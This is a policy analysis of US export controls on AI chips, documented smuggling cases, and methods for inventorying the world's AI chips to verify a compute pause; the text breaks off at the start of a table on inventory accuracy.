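Since November 2023, the licence requirement has also covered sales to companies outside China if their headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* summarises.

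Exporters had some reason to be unsure, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations, and BIS then declined to enforce that rule. The guidance removes that uncertainty, but exporters still have to find out who owns their customers. They depend largely on company registers and on what customers tell them, and a buyer who wants to hide a Chinese parent company can place other companies between itself and the parent.

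The November 2026 rule goes further and requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil even if the buyer has no Chinese parent. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) observes that the four South-East Asian countries had become top-ten importers of AI chips as US controls on China tightened. BIS will judge each application partly by how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. The rule also restricts data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

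If the buyer of the 125 servers were Microsoft instead of a Malaysian company, the seller would need no licence. The rule exempts shipments to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that the supplier reports them to BIS every month. As National Law Review lists them, the fields of the report are:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
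- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the detailed classification number
- the product name and the seller's product code (SKU)
- TPP
- quantity
- the date of the transaction

Suppliers must file the report by the first business day of the following month. The first reports, covering the last days of November, were due on 1 December. BIS has published instructions and warns that they may change.

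Unlike a licence, which records what BIS allowed the seller to ship, the monthly report shows a verifier which transactions took place. The reporting requirement also applies to anyone who exports the chips, re-exports them from another country or transfers them within one, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. A direct shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia would therefore appear in the report, even though it never appears in US customs data. Because the report gives the TPP and quantity for every sale, BIS can add up the new computing power that each American company receives in each of the five countries. A thousand H200s would show up as about 15.8 million TPP, or 1,000 H100-equivalents.

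The list doesn't include serial numbers, though, so an inspector could not use the report alone to tell whether the chips in a building are the ones the supplier delivered. The reports also start in November 2026, so they don't cover years of earlier purchases. Some late shipments won't be covered either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that goods already on their way when BIS published the rule could still travel under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days, by 19 December.

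### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has separate rules, based on a list of trusted companies. On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the country out of two restricted groups and into Country Group A:5, which consists mainly of close US allies. Membership would normally let any company there buy AI chips without a licence, unless it had a prohibited owner. BIS instead limited licence-free access to approved recipients, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

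Freifeld reported for Reuters that the approved recipients include the UAE government, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and American companies operating there, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. The November 2026 rule keeps this arrangement. Holland & Knight describe a licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. An approved company would therefore need a licence to sell its chips to an unapproved one in the UAE.

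Under this kind of approval, BIS examines the buyer once instead of every shipment. This is quicker for companies, but BIS doesn't receive a licence application each time G42 buys more chips. Unless the terms of approval require regular reports, a verifier would have to ask Nvidia or G42 how many chips had arrived.

### Approved, shipped and installed

Licence records are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the act. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details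 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some recipients only after BIS had approved their licences.

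Few of these chips seem to have reached China. By May, about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. There is no public figure for how many arrived, and even an exact count would not show how many are running in data centres and how many are still in boxes.

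A verifier who treated approvals as deliveries would probably greatly overestimate China's computing power. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as slightly more, so the approved chips would amount to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents if companies had delivered them all. That is enough for about 270 simultaneous training runs of 10^25 FLOP, each lasting 90 days.

Approval, export and installation each need different evidence. BIS knows what it approved. Customs filings can show what left the United States, and they should be fairly complete for these chips because the policy requires the chips to leave from there. Someone has to visit the data centre or get reliable information from its operator to find out what the customer installed.

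### What the records leave out

The biggest gap in export records is sales within the United States. A sale from Nvidia to an American company for a data centre in Texas is not an export, so it needs no licence or export filing, however many chips it involves. Under the rule on H200s for China, BIS collects only one figure about the home market, which is the number of chips of the same model that the exporter has shipped to US customers. BIS needs the figure to apply the 50 per cent limit and asks for it only when a company wants to sell that model to China. The figure doesn't include customers' addresses. Under a pause, Chinese inspectors would care most about American data centres, but they could learn almost nothing about them from export records.

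Export controls have also left little record of many foreign sales, including Nvidia's sales of A100s to China before October 2022, the A800s and H800s that followed, and most purchases in Singapore and Malaysia before last month. A German company buying chips for a data centre in Frankfurt generally still needs no licence. The sellers have invoices, but BIS would have to request them from each company, and the five-year requirement to keep them has begun to expire for the oldest sales.

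Resale is harder to follow because the original seller may know nothing about it. If the Malaysian cloud company sells 40 of its 125 servers to another local company next year, it now needs a licence for that transfer within the country. A company that intends to break the rules will not apply for one, and Nvidia's records will still list the servers under the first buyer. The importing country can help track resales. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice before anyone exports US-made AI chips from its territory, but this would not reveal a sale from one data centre in Johor to another.

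US records contain the least information about chips that China makes for itself. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate US export controls, but the warning didn't require Huawei to report how many it makes or who buys them. The duties on foundries give BIS information about TSMC's customers but have little force over a Chinese factory making chips for a Chinese designer. When Huawei sells those chips to a data centre in Shenzhen, no company involved has any reason to report the sale to BIS.

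## How chips leave the recorded path

AI chip smuggling usually starts with a lawful sale. A company with a plausible reason to buy servers orders them, the seller files an invoice and a statement about the end user, and the chips then go on to China. Most public knowledge comes from criminal cases in which prosecutors have yet to prove most of their claims.

### A false end user

On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small Californian company. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the indictment, which accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers. Lui allegedly gave manufacturers documents that named end users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then hired freight companies to move the servers from there to China. One order, worth about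 $7.6 million, was for 27 servers with H100s. The packing list said they were shipped from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one of Lui's partners emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

If this is true, the packing list was accurate, since the servers did go to Malaysia, but the end-user documents were false. BIS had no licence application to examine because such sales did not require one until the November 2026 rule. BIS would now learn the buyer's name before the servers left, but someone who lies to a manufacturer about the end user could also lie to BIS.

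The payments were harder to disguise. According to prosecutors, Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Shipping companies normally charge for carrying servers and have little reason to buy them, so a bank or auditor who saw these transfers would have had good reason to ask questions.

### Goods under another name

The declared buyer can also be in the United States. In that case, the first document a government sees is the customs filing for shipping the chips abroad.

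In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They lied about the goods and recipients on the shipping papers, and received more than $50 million from China. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* describes one shipment. Hsu inspected the chips in North Carolina on 12 November 2024 and sent paperwork that called them "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong without a licence. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped another 32 chips in Atlanta.

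The same investigation led to charges against two other men, and these remain allegations. Prosecutors say that Fanyue Gong's associates bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries who claimed to be buying for customers in the US or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Chinese technology company, allegedly helped find people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

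An exporter can evade the chips' classification by falsely declaring them as generic parts. Nobody then looks for a licence, and a customs officer who opens the box sees an unfamiliar brand. The new licence requirement for South-East Asia would stop such a shipment only if someone recognised the chips.

Other prosecutions follow similar patterns. Prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting chips to China, allegedly using a front company called Janford Realtor (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). In another case, three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and send them through Thailand (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). Sentences can be as short as the one year and one day that a court in California gave a Chinese national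 in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### Dummy servers

The Super Micro case is the most worrying for a verifier because the alleged smugglers prepared for inspections. Super Micro Computer is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Super Micro isn't a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

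The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how servers allegedly reached China. A South-East Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, ordered the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 in another country. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

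Between 2024 and 2025, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers, a figure that news reports often mistake for the amount smuggled. Prosecutors claim that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole period, but they give a value only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went there.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. According to Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting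 $2.5 billion* (2026), Sun allegedly sent photographs and videos of servers to one auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at Company-1's expense.

The servers in the pictures were fakes. Prosecutors say the group set up thousands of non-working replicas in rented warehouses, including for a company audit in August 2025. The real servers had already gone. When the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December, the group reused some of the replicas. Sun and a broker allegedly softened the glue on labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, moved them onto the replicas and their boxes, and repacked everything, while surveillance cameras filmed them.

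In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang.

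Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's unnamed sources identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI programme, and said that some of the servers went to Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba denies dealing with OBON or Super Micro and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. OBON's chief executive also denies involvement, according to Head Topics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China*.

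### Taiwan, Megaspeed and an empty office

In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese city of Keelung charged several managers over the export of 130 Super Micro servers to China (Stan, 2026, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*). ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that one of the accused worked for Nvidia and two for Super Micro. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight defendants rather than nine. If each server held eight chips, the 130 servers would amount to about 2,400 H100-equivalents, which could train a model with more than 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, seven times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The charges are unproven, but they suggest that a verifier should not assume a manufacturer's own staff will report a diversion.

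Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is suspected of sending chips to China, but nobody has publicly established that it did. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, made that decision after Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling, but that it and the Justice Department are still investigating. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the same hearing that Megaspeed's chips were "reportedly popping up illegally" in Shanghai.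 Nvidia's sales records can't resolve the dispute because they don't show where the chips are now.

Even the licensing process can leave basic doubts about the buyer. One company that received approval for H200s had an office in Beijing that appeared vacant. The company may have moved or may keep its servers elsewhere, so this isn't evidence of smuggling. But BIS would need to know where the company operates before it could check what happened to the chips.

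### How many chips have been smuggled

Court cases usually give values in dollars, so the number of chips has to be estimated. Lui's alleged order of 27 servers works out at about $281,000 per server, or $35,000 per H100 at eight chips per server. Dividing the dollar values in the other cases by that price per chip gives a rough estimate of how many chips each involved.

| Case | Value | Chips at $35,000 each | Largest 90-day training run | Status |
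|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | $160 million | 4,500 | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Admitted, but includes failed attempts |
| Earthmade | $300 million | 8,500 | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Alleged |
| Super Micro, spring 2025 | $510 million | 14,500 | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Alleged; one guilty plea |
| All sales to Company-1 | $2.5 billion | 71,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Purchases, not proven diversion |

These figures are calculated as if every chip were an H100 and all the chips in a case ended up in one cluster. But the Super Micro servers included B200s, which are more expensive and more powerful, and smugglers may sell to many customers. Nothing in the charges shows that anyone used the chips for a single large training run.

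The best-known estimate of the total is from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Their estimate predates the Super Micro indictment and covers only one year, so it does not measure the current stock. The uncertainty matters a great deal for judging China's total computing power, but under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, even 10,000 smuggled chips would be a serious failure.

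The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities discover. Earthmade, Hao Global and the spring 2025 part of the Super Micro case together come to about $970 million, or 27,500 chips at Lui's price. The total over the period of those cases would be about 55,000 chips if investigators find half of all smuggled chips, and 550,000 if they find one in twenty. It is impossible to tell from these cases which is closer, because investigators probably catch careless smugglers more often than careful ones.

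Trade figures don't show how many chips are smuggled either. Nvidia reported that customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of its revenue in the financial year to January 2025, but less than 2 per cent of its revenue came from goods it shipped there. Most of the gap is ordinary business, because multinational companies often pay for servers through a Singapore office and install them elsewhere. Counting the whole gap as smuggling would greatly exaggerate the problem, though some of it may come from purchases by front companies.

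Estimates also differ in what they count. A researcher might count chips, H100-equivalents or dollars, and might include attempted shipments or only completed ones. The same servers can appear in a newspaper investigation, an indictment and an online advertisement, so an analyst who adds up the figures from all three may count them three times. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which isn't smuggling and is often lawful, but evidence that a Chinese model was trained on Nvidia chips may not show whether the chips were smuggled or rented.

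### How much BIS can check

BIS is small for the job it has. Its budget was about $191 million for 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. Company-1's alleged purchases were worth 13 times the 2025 budget. BIS's several hundred staff also control exports of aircraft parts, machine tools, chemicals and many other goods to the whole world.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has about a dozen officers abroad. In 2025, according to Grunewald and Fist, just one was responsible for South-East Asia and Australia, the region through which most of the alleged smuggling routes run. BIS can also borrow staff from embassies or send investigators from the United States. In recent years it has carried out more than a thousand end-use checks annually, but these cover every kind of controlled product, so a buyer of AI servers in Malaysia had little reason to expect a visit.

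Inspections can also come too late. The Commerce Department inspected Company-1's servers in December 2025, about 200 days after the alleged shipments of April and May. A single cluster of 14,500 H100s running for all that time could have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A late discovery can still help enforce export controls, because it can lead to prosecution and stop the next shipment, but under a pause the forbidden model may already have been trained.

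The November 2026 rule gives BIS better information about South-East Asia but also a longer list of buyers to visit. Unless the bureau gets more inspectors, its current staff will have to take on the extra visits.

### What Nvidia knew and what it could know

Nvidia long maintained that smuggling was impractical. Maruccia reports that in November 2025, after the Florida arrests, company spokesman John Rizzo said Nvidia's "rigorous" controls tracked all sales of its chips, even older ones on second-hand markets. He argued that data centres are too large and complex to build from smuggled parts, and that Nvidia doesn't repair or support restricted products. After the Super Micro indictment, the company repeated the point about support and called diversion "a losing proposition across the board", according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia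 hardware*. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that when Lui was arrested, Nvidia said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions.

Smuggled chips are less valuable without support, but they are still useful. Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing banned Nvidia chips. The Super Micro case also weakens the argument about complexity, because the alleged smugglers dealt in thousands of finished servers, so their customers did not have to assemble a data centre from loose parts.

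Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a different account when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law. He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' parts and sell the finished machines to data centres and cloud companies. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

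This fairly describes how Nvidia's business works. In the Super Micro case, for example, Company-1 ordered its servers from Super Micro. But that description is hard to reconcile with Rizzo's claim that Nvidia tracks all sales of its chips. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Warren accusing Huang of lying when he denied that there was evidence of smuggling and when he said that Nvidia had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Even if Nvidia counted honestly, the result could be misleading if the customer chose what to show.

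Megaspeed was also within Nvidia's reach, since Nvidia had sales records, tried to inspect shipments and was able to stop selling to it. Huang testified that he learned of the government's investigation sometime in 2024 and first suspected diversion "around 2025", but Nvidia didn't stop selling to Megaspeed until June 2025. This suggests that Nvidia could have acted earlier, even without being able to track every chip, though it doesn't prove the company knew of any smuggling.

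KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Teter testified to two House committees the day before the Senate hearing, and that lawmakers said afterwards he had contradicted Huang. Brian Mast, who chairs one of the committees, thought Nvidia's controls were probably suited to a company that made chips for video games. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Huang has promised a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software to track chips. The senators also want to know what the government did with its own information, and have authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear on 17 December.

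### Inspecting a customer who may be lying

Documents identify the declared buyer, and several can agree because the same person supplied the information in all of them. Company-1's orders, end-user papers and leases were allegedly consistent with one another. A verifier therefore needs evidence from someone outside the transaction. If Company-1 had bought 71,000 H100s and kept them running, the chips alone would have drawn about 50 megawatts, and the electricity company would have a record of that use, which a forged lease could not create. This check fails if the owner claims that the servers are still in boxes, but $2.5 billion of unused servers would be a reason to investigate.

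Visits need similar distrust, because the serial number on a box doesn't prove what is inside. An inspector who switches on servers and tests their chips is much harder to fool, and a random sample is enough. By the same sampling formula that applies to training runs, if one server in ten is a dummy, testing 22 gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If all of them are dummies, testing one is enough. The inspector must choose which servers to test, and the owner must not have time to bring in working ones from another site. When an owner blocks a visit, as Megaspeed reportedly did, the verifier should treat the chips as missing until someone has seen them.

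Sellers should not be responsible for inspecting their own customers. Super Micro's compliance staff were apparently right to be suspicious, but the executives accused of overruling them had sales to protect. The alleged front company provided one in every 20 dollars of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, argued against relying on sellers in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), published the day after prosecutors unsealed the indictment. Sellers still have to hand over their records, because nobody else knows as much about the first sale. But an inspector whose employer profits from the sale, or who accepts hospitality from the buyer, has a reason not to look closely.

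Diverted chips would be harder to detect during a pause. Company-1 allegedly used rented warehouses and a hair dryer to deceive Super Micro and the US government. A government hiding its own training run could also control the electricity company, the customs service and the inspectors' visas.

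## Building an inventory of the world's AI chips

A government can falsify its own customs records, but it has much less control over foreign factories. A verifier who knows how many AI chips the factories made and where they sent them can work out how many each country should have and compare that with what inspectors find. Scher and Thiergart propose first locating the chips as of a starting date, through owners' declarations and inspections or by monitoring factories, and then keeping those chips under watch.

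### Counting along the production chain

A foundry, usually TSMC, makes the processors for AI chips on silicon wafers. Each wafer yields dozens of dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Memory companies separately make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the processor quickly. A packaging plant joins dies and HBM into a finished chip, and a server maker installs it in a server.

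| Stage | What the records can count | Who holds them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Orders to the foundry, by model | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | An order is not yet a chip |
| Wafer fabrication | Wafers and working dies | TSMC, and SMIC in China | The same production lines make phone processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory stacks, by customer | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Chips differ in how much memory they carry |
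| Packaging | Finished chips and failures | TSMC and a few other firms | A plant could report good chips as failures |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers of chips and servers | Super Micro, Dell and many others | Many companies in many countries |
| Sale | Units and first buyer | Designers, server makers, resellers | The first buyer may not be the final owner |

Packaging is probably the best stage at which to count AI chips, because it is where the parts become a usable chip and few plants can do it. Nearly all high-end AI chips go through a TSMC process called CoWoS, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much AI hardware exists. Industry analysts put TSMC's capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, but an inspector at the plant could count the chips.

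The other stages provide cross-checks. Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM. If memory companies delivered enough for a million H200s and the packaging plant reports only 900,000, inspectors would need an explanation for the other 100,000. Packaging sometimes fails and ruins both the die and its memory, so the plant would have to keep the failed units for inspectors to see.

Outsiders without this access have to estimate chip numbers from revenue. Epoch AI divides TSMC's $8 billion revenue from its 3-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025 by an estimated $20,000 per wafer and gets 400,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. For Nvidia, Epoch splits revenue between chip models and divides by estimated prices. This gives 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation and 2.54 million of the next, Blackwell, outside China up to October 2025. Nvidia's own figures were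 4 million and 3 million. Epoch's Blackwell estimate is 460,000 chips below Nvidia's figure, a difference equivalent to about a million H100s, even though Epoch has better data on Nvidia than on any other company.

The counts also refer to different dates. A chip reaches its buyer about ten weeks after its wafer is finished. Based on figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, chip companies shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace, roughly 3.5 million were between the foundry and the customer at any moment. Nvidia also reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of that year, which an inventory based on sales would miss. Everyone therefore has to count on the same day and include unfinished and unsold chips.

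Customs data cannot replace factory records, partly because many chips cross borders inside other products. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), the United States must import about 15 per cent of the world's chips of all kinds to meet its needs but reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, 3 per cent of the world total.

### The balance and the unexplained remainder

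Once there is an opening count, the verifier can update it like a warehouse's stock:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Suppose a country starts the year with 7.2 million H100-equivalents, makes 2.6 million, imports 500,000, exports 200,000 and scraps 100,000. It should end the year with 10 million. If inspectors find only 9.9 million, 100,000, or 1 per cent, are unaccounted for. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 3 × 10^26 in 90 days. A 1 per cent error would be acceptable in most warehouses, but here it could hide a training run 300 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

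Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, except for chips in transit. An owner can easily report a working chip as scrap and keep it, so inspectors would have to watch the destruction or collect the remains. The ledger should list each chip model separately and convert to H100-equivalents only at the end. Otherwise an owner could use a surplus of one model to hide missing chips of another.

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same equation for uranium and plutonium and calls the remainder "material unaccounted for". In plants that process powders and liquids, inspectors expect some remainder, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. For countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the remainder should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. Chips are countable too, so once each has a reliable record, a missing chip means someone has made a mistake,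 lost it, destroyed it without reporting it, or hidden it.

The Agency also compares the remainder with the amount that would matter, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, regardless of the plant's size. A plant that handles 8 tonnes a year with an error of 1 per cent could lose track of 80 kilograms. Old stocks are harder to account for. When the US government added up its plutonium in 1996, it could not explain 2.8 of the 111 tonnes it had made or acquired since the 1940s, even though it owned the material and had every reason to guard it.

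### How many AI chips exist

Companies had sold AI chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. About 16 million of these were running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. No later world total is available, but quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that growth holds through 2026, companies will have sold about 33 million more by the end of December, for a total of roughly 50 million. Google's chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter.

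These totals are uncertain. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90 per cent ranges for particular chips run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The database starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other companies, and it doesn't subtract retired chips.

| Split | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| By owner | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 71%; Chinese companies just over 5% | Stock at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips |
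| By country | United States 72%; China about 10% | Where computing power has ended up since 2022 |
| By chip designer | Nvidia 66%; Google 22%; AMD 5%; Amazon 5%; Huawei 3% | Shipments in the last quarter of 2025 |

The five American companies' share has risen from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google has the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that nearly 4 million of these (between 3.1 and 4.5 million) come from Google's own chips, called TPUs. A verifier who can inspect these five companies could account for most of the world's computing power, though the ownership data don't give the chips' locations. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a "significant minority" belongs to a category called "Other", which would take much longer to inspect.

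The two estimates for China differ partly because the ownership figure counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and excludes smuggled chips, while the country figure comes from customs and production data and includes all the chips China makes for itself.

### China's own chips

The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count China's computing power from every source, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

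| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analysis started from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models and also got about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but with ranges this wide it could be luck. An inventory of chips inside China would leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which lowers the total to about 1.8 million.

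According to a reader's comment on the article, a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit. A treaty would have to specify which precision to use before anyone declared their computing capacity.

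Huawei makes most of the Chinese chips, and estimates of its output vary widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend chips, the bank Bernstein about 700,000, and the US Commerce Department only 200,000. The department's figure may be lower because it counted only chips that China made without foreign parts, while Huawei also used dies from TSMC and imported memory. Epoch estimates about 800,000 chips, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100s. The 170,000 H100s between the low and high estimates would be enough for about 50 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^25 FLOP each.

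Smaller Chinese companies sometimes disclose more. Cambricon, which is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, reported making 127,673 chips in 2025 and selling 117,436. Epoch excludes small chips made for other devices and estimates about 110,000 AI chips. Each has 0.26 times the performance of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic or 0.35 times in 16-bit, so the total is about 29,000 or 38,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

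Memory limits Chinese AI chip production more tightly than wafers do, so wafer supply doesn't give a useful upper limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that the Chinese foundry SMIC could produce 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, enough for tens of millions of dies a year if all of them went to Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026, although the gap should shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Inspectors in China would therefore learn more from HBM factories and memory imports than from foundries, at least for the next two years.

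Anyone building an inventory would still have to find the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images and the site's cooling equipment, that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is only about a ninth of what Huawei produced in 2024 and 2025.

### How accurate the count has to be

The larger the world's stock of AI chips, the smaller the percentage error in the inventory that a pause can tolerate. This table shows how many missing H100s would be enough for a 90-day training run, as a share of two possible world stocks.

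| Training run | Missing H100s | Share of 10 million | Share of 50 million |
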